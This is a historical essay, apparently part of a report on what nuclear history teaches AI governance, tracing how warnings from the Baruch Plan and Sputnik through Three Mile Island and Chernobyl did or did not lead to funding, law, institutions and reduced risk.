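One explanation for the Baruch Plan's failure is that Baruch ruined a promising proposal by insisting on penalties and an end to the veto. Another is that the plan would have preserved the American lead, since the Soviet Union would have had to submit to outside control while the United States still held bombs. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), a review of 43 works that look to nuclear history for guidance on AI, reports the second explanation as the Soviet objection.

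Softer terms than the Baruch Plan's would probably have failed too. According to the Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*, a Soviet diplomat, A. A. Sobolev, privately told one of Baruch's aides that his government wanted to pursue its own policies without any outside control. The Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy*, an edited collection of Soviet documents, finds that Stalin and his foreign minister followed the talks carefully without necessarily believing agreement was possible or desirable. The Soviet bomb project was already under way, and the American use of the bomb had accelerated it. The United States was bringing its armies home and would not give up its main advantage over Soviet troops in Europe without strong guarantees. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, call the failure "overdetermined"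 and date the loss of American hope to mid-1946. They caution that historians have done relatively little work on the Soviet side.

Public alarm could not overcome those interests and was already hard to sustain. In June 1946 the British weekly The Spectator (1946) wrote about the task of keeping the question before the public ten months after "the first shock of horror".

### The Soviet test and the hydrogen bomb

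On 3 September 1949 an American weather aircraft flying from Japan to Alaska collected radioactive dust on its filters. Chemists traced the dust to an atomic explosion, which the Soviet Union had carried out in Kazakhstan on 29 August, and Truman announced the news on 23 September. *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024) notes that some American policymakers had expected their monopoly to last for the foreseeable future. The Central Intelligence Agency had been less confident, but as late as 20 September its analysts gave mid-1953 as the most probable date for a Soviet bomb, a less accurate estimate than the one Bush and Conant had made in 1944.

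The Soviet test showed that a rival could build an atomic bomb, which strengthened the case for a hydrogen bomb. The physicist Edward Teller had wanted to build one since 1942, but the idea had received little support. A hydrogen bomb would use a fission explosion to set off the fusion of light atoms and could be hundreds of times as powerful as a fission bomb. After the Soviet test, Teller and his allies in Congress and the Air Force pressed for a crash programme to build it.

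In October 1949 the Atomic Energy Commission's scientific advisers, chaired by Oppenheimer, unanimously opposed a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb. Most of them hoped the United States would set an example by never building one, and recommended more fission weapons instead. Fermi and Isidor Rabi wanted to invite other countries to join a pledge not to develop it. Supporters of the programme argued that the Soviet Union would build a hydrogen bomb whatever the United States did. Andrei Sakharov, a leading designer of the Soviet hydrogen bomb, later supported this view, writing that Stalin's government would have taken American restraint for a trick or a sign of weakness.

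On 31 January 1950 Truman announced that work on the hydrogen bomb would continue, though there was no workable design until 1951. The United States tested a full-scale device in November 1952, and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb of comparable design three years later. Without the Soviet atomic test of 1949, the United States would probably still have built the weapon, since the theoretical work had never stopped, but Truman would have faced much less pressure to decide when he did.

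### NSC-68 and the money

On the day he made that decision, Truman also ordered a review of American strategy in light of the Soviet bomb. Officials led by Paul Nitze at the State Department finished the review, a secret paper numbered NSC-68, in April 1950. NSC-68 estimated that the Soviet Union would have about 200 atomic bombs by mid-1954, enough to do grave damage in a surprise attack, and called for a rapid build-up of American and allied military strength. It did not say how much the build-up would cost, although Nitze privately thought it might be around $40 billion a year.

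Truman had set a ceiling of about $13.5 billion on military spending for the fiscal year beginning in July 1950, and he did not raise it in response to NSC-68. He sent the paper back with a request for cost estimates. In May 1950 he still told reporters that the next defence budget would be smaller.

North Korea invaded South Korea on 25 June 1950. Congress then passed a series of supplementary bills that raised the military budget for fiscal 1951 to about $48 billion, and Truman formally adopted the conclusions of NSC-68 on 30 September. National defence spending rose from $13.7 billion in fiscal 1950 to $52.8 billion in fiscal 1953, or from about 5 per cent of the economy to 14 per cent.

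Most of the increase went to things other than the fighting in Korea, which cost about $30 billion, a quarter of what the government spent on defence between mid-1950 and mid-1953. Much of the rest went into the general build-up that Nitze's group had recommended, including more troops in Europe, a larger Air Force and more nuclear weapons. In fiscal 1955, after the armistice, defence spending was still $42.7 billion, about three times the level before the war.

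The invasion led to the funding, and NSC-68 influenced how it was spent. Acheson, then secretary of state, later wrote that sending troops to Korea had moved the paper's recommendations out of the realm of theory and made them budget questions. A war in Korea would have raised spending in any case, but without an existing plan for general rearmament, more of the money would probably have gone to the war itself, and budgets might have fallen further afterwards. Truman had already approved one part of the build-up in October 1949, an expansion of the plants that made material for bombs. Military planners had requested it before they knew of the Soviet test.

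### Applying the five tests

The attention test works poorly for secret warnings because there were no newspaper articles or speeches to count. For these warnings, the table instead records whether senior officials kept returning to the subject.

| Warning | Attention for a year | New money | Binding law | Lasting body | Risk fell | Type of response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Einstein's letter, 1939 | Yes, in one committee | $6,000 at first | No | No | No | Weak acceleration |
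| MAUD report, 1941 | Yes, among a few officials | Yes, about $2 billion in the end | No | Yes, through the Atomic Energy Commission | No | Acceleration |
| Hiroshima, 1945 | Yes | Not for international control | Yes at home, none between countries | Yes at home; the UN commission closed in 1952 | No | Restraint attempted, but it failed abroad |
| Soviet test, 1949 | Yes | Some | No | No | No | Acceleration |
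| NSC-68, 1950 | Yes, helped by the Korean War | Only after June 1950 | No | No | Disputed | Acceleration |

The Manhattan Project scores poorly on law because Roosevelt ran it through executive orders and secret funds. It shows that a government can act on an enormous scale without passing a statute on the subject. The Atomic Energy Commission no longer exists, but the Department of Energy and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission now have its duties.

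The entries on risk depend on which danger one means. The MAUD report could not reduce the danger of a German bomb because there was almost none, though nobody in London or Washington could have known that in 1941. NSC-68 was meant to deter a Soviet attack. Defenders of the build-up give it some of the credit for the fact that none came, but nobody knows whether Stalin or his successors would have attacked a less heavily armed United States. Between 1950 and 1960, the stock of nuclear weapons that could be used in a war grew from about 300 to more than 18,000 in the United States, and from a handful to more than 1,000 in the Soviet Union. The two governments did not accept a worldwide limit on testing until the Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963.

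## Sputnik and the Cuban missile crisis, 1957 to 1963

The Korean War brought in the money that NSC-68 had called for. Americans faced another alarm about Soviet weapons, this time without a war, when the Soviet Union launched Sputnik on 4 October 1957. Both countries had promised a satellite for the International Geophysical Year, a research programme that ran from July 1957 to December 1958, but the American public had assumed that theirs would be first. According to *Sputnik and the Race for Space*, a chapter of the 2024 book *Eisenhower for Our Time*, most people worried that the rocket that launched Sputnik could also carry a nuclear warhead to the United States. Few feared the satellite itself, a 184-pound metal sphere.

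That fear was partly justified. In August the Soviet Union had announced a successful test of an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), a rocket that can carry a warhead from one continent to another, and Sputnik confirmed that it had a very powerful rocket. But the launch gave no evidence that the Soviets could aim such a missile accurately or had more than a few. Soviet guidance systems lagged behind American ones, and the rocket had to be large partly because Soviet engineers could not yet make small, light instruments.

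### From the launch to the first American satellite

President Eisenhower's first statement called Sputnik's launch "of great scientific interest" and did not mention defence. On 8 October Donald Quarles, the deputy secretary of defense, told him that the Army's Redstone rocket could have put a satellite into orbit a year or more earlier. The administration had given the job to Vanguard, a new Navy rocket, so that the satellite would not interfere with work on missiles. Quarles also saw an advantage in the Soviet launch, because Sputnik had passed over many countries without a protest, which helped to establish that a satellite could fly over foreign territory. Eisenhower at once asked about the American reconnaissance satellite.

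The next day Eisenhower told reporters that the satellite did not raise his apprehensions "one iota", though he also said he wished the United States were further ahead in missiles. Many people took his calm to mean he was out of touch. NASA's *One Small Ball in the Air* calls his failure to appreciate the psychological side of the launch his greatest error in the episode. Senator Stuart Symington, a Democrat, had already blamed the president's budget cuts, and Senator Richard Russell, who chaired the Armed Services Committee, said the Russians now had "the ultimate weapon".

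On 3 November 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik 2, which weighed 1,121 pounds and carried a dog. Lifting it took a rocket powerful enough for an ICBM. Four days later Eisenhower announced on television that James Killian, the president of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, would become his science adviser, and that a single official would direct all missile development. On 25 November Senator Lyndon Johnson opened hearings on American missiles and satellites in a subcommittee he chaired. They lasted six weeks and included 73 witnesses, according to NASA's *60 years ago*. Johnson and Senator Stuart Symington both hoped to win the presidency in 1960.

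The first test of a complete Vanguard rocket took place on 6 December, with the press watching. The rocket climbed about a yard, fell back and exploded, and newspapers called it "Flopnik" and "Kaputnik". The Army had received permission a month earlier to prepare its own satellite, and it launched Explorer 1 on 31 January 1958.

Historians disagree about how frightened the public was. The usual account describes mass hysteria, but Yanek Mieczkowski argues that most Americans never panicked and that politicians and journalists created the crisis. A survey by the pollster Claude Robinson supports him. It found that 95 per cent of Americans had heard of Sputnik, but 40 per cent had dismissed it without serious thought, and 80 per cent thought their country was at least even with the Soviet Union or would soon catch up. Eisenhower's approval fell from 79 per cent in January 1957 to 57 per cent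 in November, but he was also facing a weak economy and a confrontation over school desegregation in Little Rock, Arkansas. Congress seems to have acted because its leading members, the press and the armed services were alarmed, or saw an advantage in the alarm.

### New agencies, loans and grants

In February 1958 the Defense Department created the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) and put all military space projects under it, because many people blamed rivalry between the services for the slow progress on missiles. Eisenhower at first wanted to leave civilian space projects there too. He said he would rather have a good Redstone missile than hit the moon, since "we didn't have any enemies on the moon". Killian and his fellow scientists persuaded him that a civilian agency would be better, and suggested building it from an aeronautics research body founded in 1915.

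Eisenhower signed the law creating the National Aeronautics and Space Administration (NASA) on 29 July 1958. NASA opened on 1 October with 8,240 staff, 8,000 of them from its predecessor, and a budget of about $340 million, including money transferred from other space programmes.

The National Defense Education Act had a longer history. For a decade the Senate had passed bills to give schools federal money, and the House had let them die. Business groups objected to federal influence over local schools, and disputes over race and church schools divided the supporters. In the Senate Historical Office interview *The National Defense Education Act* (1983), the committee clerk Stewart McClure recalls sending his chairman, Lister Hill, a memorandum soon after the launch arguing that Sputnik was their opportunity. He also takes credit for the Act's "God-awful title", chosen because few members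 of Congress would attack a defence bill. Carl Elliott, who was in charge of education bills in the House, saw the same opportunity. A colleague told the public broadcaster WHYY that Elliott heard the news while holding hearings away from Washington and said they should get home quickly because this was their chance.

Marion Folsom, the secretary of health, education and welfare, later recalled that he and Eisenhower had decided before the launch to emphasise science and mathematics, because Congress was unlikely to pass a bill for school buildings. In January 1958 Eisenhower proposed his own programme, costing $1.6 billion over four years. By McClure's account, Elliott's side then narrowed the debate in the House to whether students should get scholarships or loans. Opponents defeated the scholarships and let the rest of the bill through.

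Eisenhower signed the National Defense Education Act on 2 September 1958. In the Act's first year, the government distributed $30.5 million for student loans to 1,201 institutions and awarded 1,000 graduate fellowships (NSF, 1959). Sputnik probably determined the Act's contents as well as its timing, since earlier bills mainly concerned classrooms and teachers' pay.

The National Science Foundation (NSF), which pays for basic research, also grew quickly. According to its own figures, its spending commitments rose from $49.5 million in fiscal 1958, which began before the launch, to $132.9 million in fiscal 1959, and its commitments for education more than tripled. The foundation's *History* presents the increase as a response to Sputnik. But total commitments had more than doubled between fiscal 1956 and fiscal 1957, from $16.0 million to $38.6 million, so Congress was already willing to expand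 the foundation. Growth slowed sharply in fiscal 1958, and Sputnik probably restored the faster pace. By 1968 the foundation was committing $500.3 million a year.

### The Gaither report

In the same weeks, Eisenhower received a warning in a secret report. In April 1957 he had appointed a panel, first led by the lawyer and foundation chairman Rowan Gaither, to study a proposal to spend $40 billion on shelters against nuclear attack. The panel widened its study to all of American defence against the Soviet Union, and Paul Nitze, who had led the drafting of NSC-68, helped to write the report.

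The Security Resources Panel (1957), to use its formal name, presented its findings on 7 November. Its members warned that by 1959 the Soviet Union might be able to attack with ICBMs, and that the bombers of the Strategic Air Command would then be "almost completely vulnerable". At the time these bombers were the main American deterrent. The panel divided its recommendations into two groups:

- Measures of the highest value would cost $19 billion over the five years from 1959 to 1963. The Air Force would get its bombers into the air faster, spread them over more bases and build shelters for them. The first deployment of ICBMs would rise from 80 to 600, and that of intermediate-range missiles from 60 to 240.
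- Measures of somewhat lower value would cost another $25 billion. They included fallout shelters across the country, stronger air defences and a system to protect cities from missiles.

The annual defence budget was then about $38 billion. The panel thought existing taxes could just cover the first group, but that the whole programme would need higher taxes and cuts elsewhere.

The minutes of the presentation, in the State Department's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 343d Meeting of the National Security Council* (1957), record several objections. Eisenhower asked whether the panel meant to impose controls on the economy. He said that a group in the Kremlin would probably adopt the whole programme regardless of its effect on the people, but that Americans could not. John Foster Dulles, the secretary of state, argued that if the United States built shelters only for itself, it could write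 off its European allies. He added that the Soviet Union had made its greatest gains between 1945 and 1950, when American military superiority was at its height.

The panel's warning that bombers could be caught on the ground was sound regardless of how many missiles the Soviets had. After the meeting, the panel's director, Robert Sprague, told Eisenhower and a few others how few bombers could have taken off in time on a recent day when the force was not on alert. The Air Force had begun to correct this, and over the next few years it put a growing share of its bombers on constant alert.

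Eisenhower ended the discussion by wondering how long the report could stay secret. After questions from the press, the White House confirmed on 25 November that the panel existed. In December the Washington Post published a summary, and its reporter wrote that the report showed the United States "in the gravest danger in its history". Officials did not release the text until 1973.

Eisenhower agreed to some of the extra spending. *Sputnik and the Race for Space* estimates that the defence budget rose by about $2 billion because of Sputnik, the Gaither report and Democratic attacks combined. The Gaither panel had recommended spending $2.87 billion in 1959 on its first group of measures, or $4.73 billion on the full programme, whose annual cost would rise to almost $12 billion by 1961. Eisenhower declined to build shelters nationwide and ordered further studies instead.

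Eisenhower had evidence that his critics lacked. The panel's report had complained of "too few solid facts" about Soviet capabilities, but since 1956 American U-2 aircraft had photographed Soviet territory from 70,000 feet, and the pictures showed no preparations to deploy ICBMs. Allen Dulles, the director of central intelligence, advised him to tell the public about the flights. Eisenhower refused, which protected an important source of intelligence but left him unable to show people why he was calm.

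### The missile gap

The leak strengthened the claim that the Soviet Union was building, or would soon have, many more ICBMs than the United States. Critics called this the missile gap. A CIA history (1975) traces the controversy to an intelligence estimate of late 1957, which described the Soviet missile programme as an extremely high priority and possibly a crash effort. Later estimates had to forecast how many missiles the Soviet Union would build, and the agencies disagreed. *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961) records what each agency forecast in 1960. The last row of the table gives what American analysts later believed the Soviet Union had. It draws on the State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961) and on a State Department copy of a later intelligence estimate.

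| Soviet ICBMs ready to launch | Mid-1961 | Mid-1963 |
|---|---|---|
| Air Force forecast | 200 | 700 |
| CIA forecast | 150 | 400 |
| Army and Navy forecast | 50 | 200 |
| Later American estimate | 10 to 25 (September 1961) | 105 to 120 (October 1963) |

Even the lowest forecast was too high, and the highest came from the Air Force, which would operate most of the new American missiles. Public claims were higher still. According to Military Wiki, the columnist Joseph Alsop wrote in 1959 that the Soviet Union might have 1,500 ICBMs by 1963, against 130 American ones. Robert McNamara, later the secretary of defense, said that Symington, who had been the first secretary of the Air Force, passed its inflated figures to John F. Kennedy.

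Kennedy used the phrase "missile gap" in the Senate in August 1958 and made it part of his 1960 presidential campaign. In a speech quoted in the JFK Library's *50th Anniversary of the Missile Gap Controversy*, he blamed "complacent miscalculations" and "penny-pinching budget cutbacks". He may have believed the figures at first. But Day's *Of myths and missiles* shows that he received a detailed intelligence briefing during the campaign that covered the missile gap, so by then he had at least heard that the gap was in doubt.

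The evidence that settled how many long-range missiles the Soviet Union had came mostly from satellites. In May 1960 the Soviet Union shot down a U-2 spy plane, which ended the flights over its territory. That August the United States recovered the first film from Corona, a secret satellite that photographed the ground and dropped its film back to earth in a capsule. Each U-2 flight had covered only a strip of the country, so analysts could always suppose that the missiles they hadn't found were somewhere else. Repeated satellite passes left fewer places for them to be. By September 1961 the analysts had enough new evidence to cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers. The CIA's history also gives some of the credit to spies and intercepted communications.

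McNamara told reporters in February 1961 that there was no missile gap, and the White House disowned the remark. Kennedy still deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles, far more ICBMs than the Soviet Union had at the time. In a conversation Kennedy later taped in the Oval Office, McNamara called the gap a myth that had done great harm.

Some of the build-up would have happened without the false alarm. The United States had spent $1.4 billion on missiles in 1957, before Sputnik, and work on Minuteman began under Eisenhower. The Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny* criticises Kennedy's claims but allows that the Gaither report and the hearings in Congress led in one sense to a "necessary and overdue adjustment". Bombers that could not take off in time were a real weakness, and submarines and missiles in underground silos were harder to destroy. This is a stronger argument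 for protecting the force than for building so many missiles. Without the supposed missile gap, Kennedy would probably have built fewer, though the Air Force was asking for many more than he approved.

### Thirteen days over Cuba

In October 1961 a senior American official announced that the United States was well ahead in nuclear weapons. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had been boasting of long-range missiles he did not have, but he had plenty of shorter-range ones. In 1962 he sent some of them to Cuba, where they could reach much of the United States. He wanted to protect Cuba from an American invasion and to narrow the American lead. Historians disagree about which reason mattered more. If it was the American lead, then the American build-up, which began with a false alarm, helped to cause the most dangerous crisis of the Cold War.

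A U-2 photographed the missile sites on 14 October 1962. Kennedy's advisers considered an air strike, but he chose a naval blockade, which he announced on 22 October. On 28 October Khrushchev agreed to remove the missiles in return for a public American promise not to invade Cuba. Kennedy also promised privately to withdraw American missiles from Turkey.

During the crisis both leaders lost control of some of their own forces. On 27 October a Soviet crew in Cuba shot down a U-2 and killed its pilot without approval from Moscow. The same day another U-2 strayed over Soviet territory by mistake, and both sides sent up fighters. American ships dropped practice depth charges to force a Soviet submarine to the surface, not knowing it carried a nuclear torpedo. Messages between the leaders were also slow. A long letter from Khrushchev on 26 October took nearly 12 hours to reach Washington in full,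 and he broadcast his final acceptance on Moscow radio to save time. Kennedy later told an aide that he had put the chance of war between one in three and even.

The near miss over Cuba alarmed Kennedy and Khrushchev instead of reassuring them, partly because they had managed the crisis themselves and did not have to rely on an analyst to judge how close it had come. They also faced the same danger. After Sputnik, American officials could respond by building more rockets, but more weapons could not have protected either leader from an officer who fired without orders or a letter that arrived too late. Faster communication would help both. Both could also present the outcome at home as a success, which made further dealings easier.

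The missile crisis also strengthened the case for building more weapons. Soviet leaders resolved not to negotiate from such weakness again, and by about 1970 they had more ICBMs than the United States. War Room, a US Army War College publication, also dates the mass construction of American fallout shelters to the missile crisis, though Kennedy had already asked Congress for shelter money during the 1961 Berlin crisis.

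### The hotline and the test ban

American and Soviet negotiators signed the hotline agreement in Geneva on 20 June 1963, and the link opened on 30 August. It used teleprinters rather than telephones because written messages gave each side time to translate accurately and think before answering. American and Soviet leaders first used it in a crisis during the 1967 Arab–Israeli war. People who want an American–Chinese channel for AI incidents cite it as a model.

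Before the missile crisis, the United States had proposed fast communications between heads of government in April 1962, and the Soviet Union had made a similar proposal in July. Each proposal was part of a plan for general disarmament that had little chance of success. After the crisis, the two governments separated the communications link from those plans and agreed on it within eight months.

The test ban took much longer. In March 1954 an American hydrogen bomb test in the Pacific spread radioactive fallout over inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the boat's crew died. Campaigners and governments began to call for an end to testing. Formal talks between the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union opened in Geneva in October 1958, and all three paused their tests until the Soviet Union resumed in September 1961.

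The main obstacle to banning all nuclear tests was verification. Aircraft and ground stations could detect explosions in the air from far away, but instruments could not always tell a small underground explosion from an earthquake. The Americans therefore wanted to inspect suspicious sites on Soviet territory, which the Soviet government regarded as spying. To avoid this dispute, Eisenhower suggested in 1959 starting with a ban on tests in the atmosphere. In August 1962 the Americans and British tabled a draft treaty that banned tests in the air, under water and in space and required no inspections. The Soviet Union rejected it.

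Soon after the crisis, Khrushchev wrote to Kennedy that the time had come to end nuclear testing. He offered two or three inspections a year for a complete ban, but the Americans asked for at least seven. Kennedy announced new talks in Moscow in a conciliatory speech on 10 June 1963, and in July Khrushchev accepted the partial ban. The negotiators finished in ten days because they could work from the 1962 draft. The three governments signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty on 5 August. The Senate approved it by 80 votes to 19 in September, after Kennedy had promised the military a vigorous programme of underground tests.

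The crisis probably brought the partial test ban forward by some years, since Khrushchev refused almost the same text two months before the crisis and accepted it nine months afterwards. A partial ban might well have come anyway, because both sides had finished large series of tests in 1961 and 1962, and Khrushchev was falling out with China, which opposed the treaty and wanted its own bomb. The Option Space, a newsletter on AI governance, argues that the hotline and the treaty provided a basis for wider agreements, the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 and the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks accords of 1972.

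### The bombs at Goldsboro

An earlier near miss had no such effect. On the night of 23 January 1961, a B-52 bomber leaking fuel broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, killing three of its eight crew. It dropped two hydrogen bombs of nearly 4 megatons, each more than 200 times as powerful as the bomb dropped on Hiroshima. One came down by parachute and went through most of the steps needed to detonate. The other buried itself in a field, and the Air Force never recovered all of it.

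Newspapers reported the crash, and the Air Force said there had been no danger of a nuclear explosion. The physicist Ralph Lapp claimed in a 1962 book that all but one of a bomb's safety devices had failed, but readers had no way to check this. In 1969 Parker Jones, a safety specialist at one of the weapons laboratories, reviewed Lapp's account in a secret memorandum. He corrected some details but concluded that a single low-voltage switch had prevented a catastrophe, and that a stray electrical current could have defeated the switch. The public saw the memorandum only in 2013, after the journalist Eric Schlosser obtained it through a freedom of information request.

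Senior officials knew much earlier. McNamara told a closed meeting in January 1963 that chance alone had prevented an explosion. Engineers worked on safer bombs during the 1960s, but bombers kept flying with live hydrogen bombs. The Air Force cut back these flights after a crash in 1966 scattered plutonium over farmland in Spain, and stopped them after another contaminated the ice off Greenland in 1968. The government could not keep either crash secret because both happened on allies' territory. Earlier publicity might have ended the flights sooner, but that is a guess, since the government could also have pointed to the switch as proof that the safeguards worked.

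### Scoring the warnings

The judgements about attention in the table rest on hearings, bills and election campaigns.

| Warning | Attention for a year | New money | Binding law | Lasting body | Risk fell | Type of response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sputnik, 1957 | Yes | Yes, for research and education | Yes | Yes, NASA and ARPA (now DARPA) | No, Soviet missiles multiplied | Acceleration |
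| Gaither report, 1957 | Yes, after the leak | Part of about $2 billion | No | No | Probably, for bombers on the ground | Acceleration |
| Missile gap, 1957 to 1961 | Yes | Yes | No | No | The claimed danger did not exist | Acceleration |
| Goldsboro, 1961 | No | Unclear | No | No | Not for years | Very little |
| Cuban missile crisis, 1962 | Yes | Little needed | Yes, the treaty | The hotline, but no new organisation | Yes for fallout, unknown for war | Restraint, and Soviet acceleration |

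Sputnik scores best on the first four tests, and the missile gap warning passes two of them even though it was wrong. The 1963 test ban treaty sharply reduced fallout, though France and China did not sign it and later tested weapons in the atmosphere. The treaty did not slow weapons development much, and the United States carried out more nuclear tests after 1963 than before, nearly all of them underground.

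## Reactor accidents and the ozone hole, 1974 to 2011

The test ban treaty of 1963 ended the public argument over fallout, but many Americans still feared low levels of radiation. According to Samuel Walker's history *Three Mile Island* (2004), that fear contributed to protests that helped stop planned nuclear power stations in New York and California. In the early 1970s the Union of Concerned Scientists, a small group founded at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, warned that a reactor could lose its cooling water and melt. It recruited the consumer campaigner Ralph Nader to spread the message. Critics of nuclear power were therefore well organised by the time a reactor in Pennsylvania partly melted.

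### Three Mile Island

At about 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, pumps stopped working that supplied water to the steam generators, which carried heat away from the second reactor at Three Mile Island. The reactor shut itself down as designed, but its fuel kept giving off heat. Pressure in the cooling system rose, and a relief valve opened to lower it. The valve then stuck open instead of closing, and cooling water escaped as steam for more than two hours. The valve's indicator light in the control room showed only that a signal to close had been sent.

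The operators therefore did not know the reactor was losing water. No instrument measured the water level around the fuel, so they judged it from the level in a connected tank, which looked high enough. They worried about overfilling the system and cut back the emergency cooling water that had come on automatically. The fuel overheated and about half of it melted. Engineers first saw the damage in 1982, when they put cameras into the reactor.

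Very little radiation escaped from the building. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident* estimates that the 2 million people in the area received an average of 1 millirem above the natural background, about a sixth of the dose from a chest X-ray. *The Need for Change* (1979), the report of the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island, cites a projection of 0.7 extra cancer deaths among those 2 million people, of whom about 325,000 would eventually die of cancer anyway. It concludes that the main harm to health was severe but short-lived mental stress.

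Officials caused some of that stress. On the third day, staff at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors, misread a release of radiation and recommended an evacuation. Governor Richard Thornburgh advised pregnant women and preschool children within five miles to leave. Over the weekend, other NRC officials wrongly believed that hydrogen inside the reactor might explode. About 140,000 people left the area, most of them without being told to. *The China Syndrome*, a film about a cover-up at a nuclear plant, had opened 12 days before the accident.

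Three Mile Island was preceded by a clear warning. In September 1977 the same kind of valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators there also interrupted the emergency cooling, but one of them closed a backup valve in time. Thirteen months before Three Mile Island, an engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, which had supplied both reactors, urged the company to send operators clear instructions because the same mistake in other circumstances could cause a very serious accident. No instructions went out. The NRC's notice about Davis-Besse described a valve malfunction but left out the operators' actions. An NRC inspector spent five months trying to interest his superiors in the problem and reached two of the agency's commissioners only a week before the accident.

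### The Kemeny Commission and the industry's inspectors

President Carter chose the 12 members of the commission partly because they had no strong views for or against nuclear power. Their chairman was John Kemeny, a mathematician and the president of Dartmouth College, and they had six months to do their work. They examined what would have happened if one more thing had gone wrong, and calculated that the building would probably have held even if the fuel had melted through the reactor vessel. They could not be certain, and they wrote that the accident was too serious to tolerate either way.

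The commission blamed people and organisations more than equipment. Engineers had studied breaks in large pipes, where automatic systems have to respond within seconds, and had neglected small leaks, which give operators time to make mistakes. More than 100 alarms went off in the first few minutes, and the operators had no way to silence the unimportant ones. The commission also thought the NRC's rules were so long and complex that companies equated compliance with safety.

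The White House accepted 38 of the commission's 44 recommendations. It rejected the most drastic, replacing the NRC's five commissioners with a single administrator, partly because no key member of Congress supported it. A proposal that the commission recommend halting new construction permits narrowly failed to win a majority of its members. The NRC stopped issuing licences anyway, and the pause on operating licences lasted 10 months.

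During and after the pause, the NRC required better operator training and clearer instruments, and installed direct telephone lines from every plant to its headquarters. In August 1980 it ruled that it would not license a new reactor without a satisfactory emergency plan for the surrounding area. The plan had to cover direct exposure within about 10 miles and contaminated food within about 50. Because state and local governments had to help write these plans, they could block a reactor by refusing. New York blocked the Shoreham plant on Long Island this way. The plant cost about $6 billion and never sold power commercially.

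The utilities also set up and funded their own inspection body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which opened in January 1980 with an annual budget of $11 million. Utility executives had realised that a serious accident at one plant could destroy the whole industry, and they wanted to limit the government's role in running their plants. INPO staff inspect plants, rate them against common standards and put pressure on the executives of poor performers, an approach that one scholar called "management by embarrassment".

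In 1987 the NRC discovered that operators at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania routinely slept on duty. It shut the plant for two years, and Walker credits INPO with getting the company's board to replace its chief executive. INPO did have influence, but the government had already closed the company's plant, so the episode is weak evidence of how well an industry could police itself without a regulator.

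### Reactor orders before and after the accident

Hultman and Koomey found that 40 per cent of reactor cancellations up to 2010 came before the Three Mile Island accident. The Energy Information Administration's *Nuclear Plant Cancellations* (1983) gives annual counts up to 1982, which show the change in 1979 in more detail.

| Years | Reactors ordered | Reactors cancelled |
|---|---|---|
| 1972 to 1974 | 107 | 14 |
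| 1975 to 1978 | 13 | 38 |
| 1979 to 1982 | 0 | 48 |

US reactor orders collapsed after 1974, four years before the Three Mile Island accident. Cancellations averaged 9.5 a year from 1975 to 1978 and 12 a year from 1979 to 1982. If the earlier rate would otherwise have continued, the accident and everything else that changed after 1978 would account for about ten extra cancellations from 1979 to 1982.

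Much else did change. The Arab oil embargo of 1973 raised fuel prices and slowed the economy, so people used less electricity than utilities had expected. In the early 1970s utilities forecast that peak demand would grow about 7 per cent a year, but by 1981 their regional forecasts ranged from 1.8 to 4.2 per cent. Interest rates reached about 20 per cent around 1980, which hurt nuclear plants more than coal plants because nuclear plants cost more and took longer to build. Utilities cited lower demand for about half of the 100 cancellations and trouble raising money for 44. Changing regulation contributed to 37, but no utility gave it as the only reason. *Was the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 the main cause* adds that costs and delays also grew in France, Germany and Britain, which had no comparable accident.

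*The effect of TMI on the electric grid* (Poberejsky and Gex, 2024) makes the opposite case, arguing that the accident halted the growth of the American reactor fleet and held back innovation, and that a larger fleet could have prevented 2.3 million premature deaths. But the fleet grew from 72 operating reactors in 1979 to 112 in 1990, because utilities finished many of the plants they had started. The argument is stronger for the years after that. Companies might have ordered reactors again once demand recovered, and the accident made this less likely by raising costs and frightening investors and the public. Another obstacle would have been a 1978 law that let independent companies sell power in competition with the utilities. The accident probably did little to start the slump in orders, but it may have done more to prolong it.

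### Chernobyl

In the early hours of 26 April 1986, a power surge during a safety test destroyed the fourth reactor at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine. The reactor had no containment, the sealed building that had kept in most of the radioactive material at Three Mile Island. *Hans Bethe and the Global Energy Problems* reports the physicist's estimate that Three Mile Island released about a millionth as much iodine as Chernobyl. Two workers died that night, and 28 more died of acute radiation sickness within months. Soviet authorities moved about 116,000 people that year and many more later.

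Soviet officials waited about 36 hours after the Chernobyl explosion before they evacuated the nearest town, and they told no other government. On 28 April 1986, workers at the Forsmark nuclear plant in Sweden set off radiation alarms, and the staff at first suspected a leak at their own plant. Similar readings elsewhere and the direction of the wind pointed to the Soviet Union. After Swedish diplomats asked, Moscow admitted that evening that there had been an accident, in a statement only a few sentences long. Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader, did not address the public about it until 14 May.

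An earlier warning had also been kept secret. In 1983, tests at a plant in Lithuania showed that the control rods in this type of reactor, which are meant to stop the reaction, could briefly speed it up as they went in. The designers knew about the flaw but did not fix it, and nobody made the danger clear to the operators at Chernobyl.

After Chernobyl, governments negotiated binding treaties through the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which was founded in 1957 to promote peaceful nuclear technology and to check that countries did not divert material to weapons. The agency could act quickly because the Soviet Union was already a member, so nobody had to negotiate over who would host the talks, and because it employed both nuclear engineers and treaty lawyers. The drafters also had a text to start from, since IAEA experts had written voluntary guidelines after Three Mile Island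 on emergency assistance and on reporting radiation releases that might cross a border.

Government experts drafted two treaties in July and August. In late August, a Soviet delegation gave an unexpectedly detailed account of the accident at a meeting in Vienna, though it put most of the blame on the operators. IAEA members adopted both treaties on 26 September, five months after the explosion.

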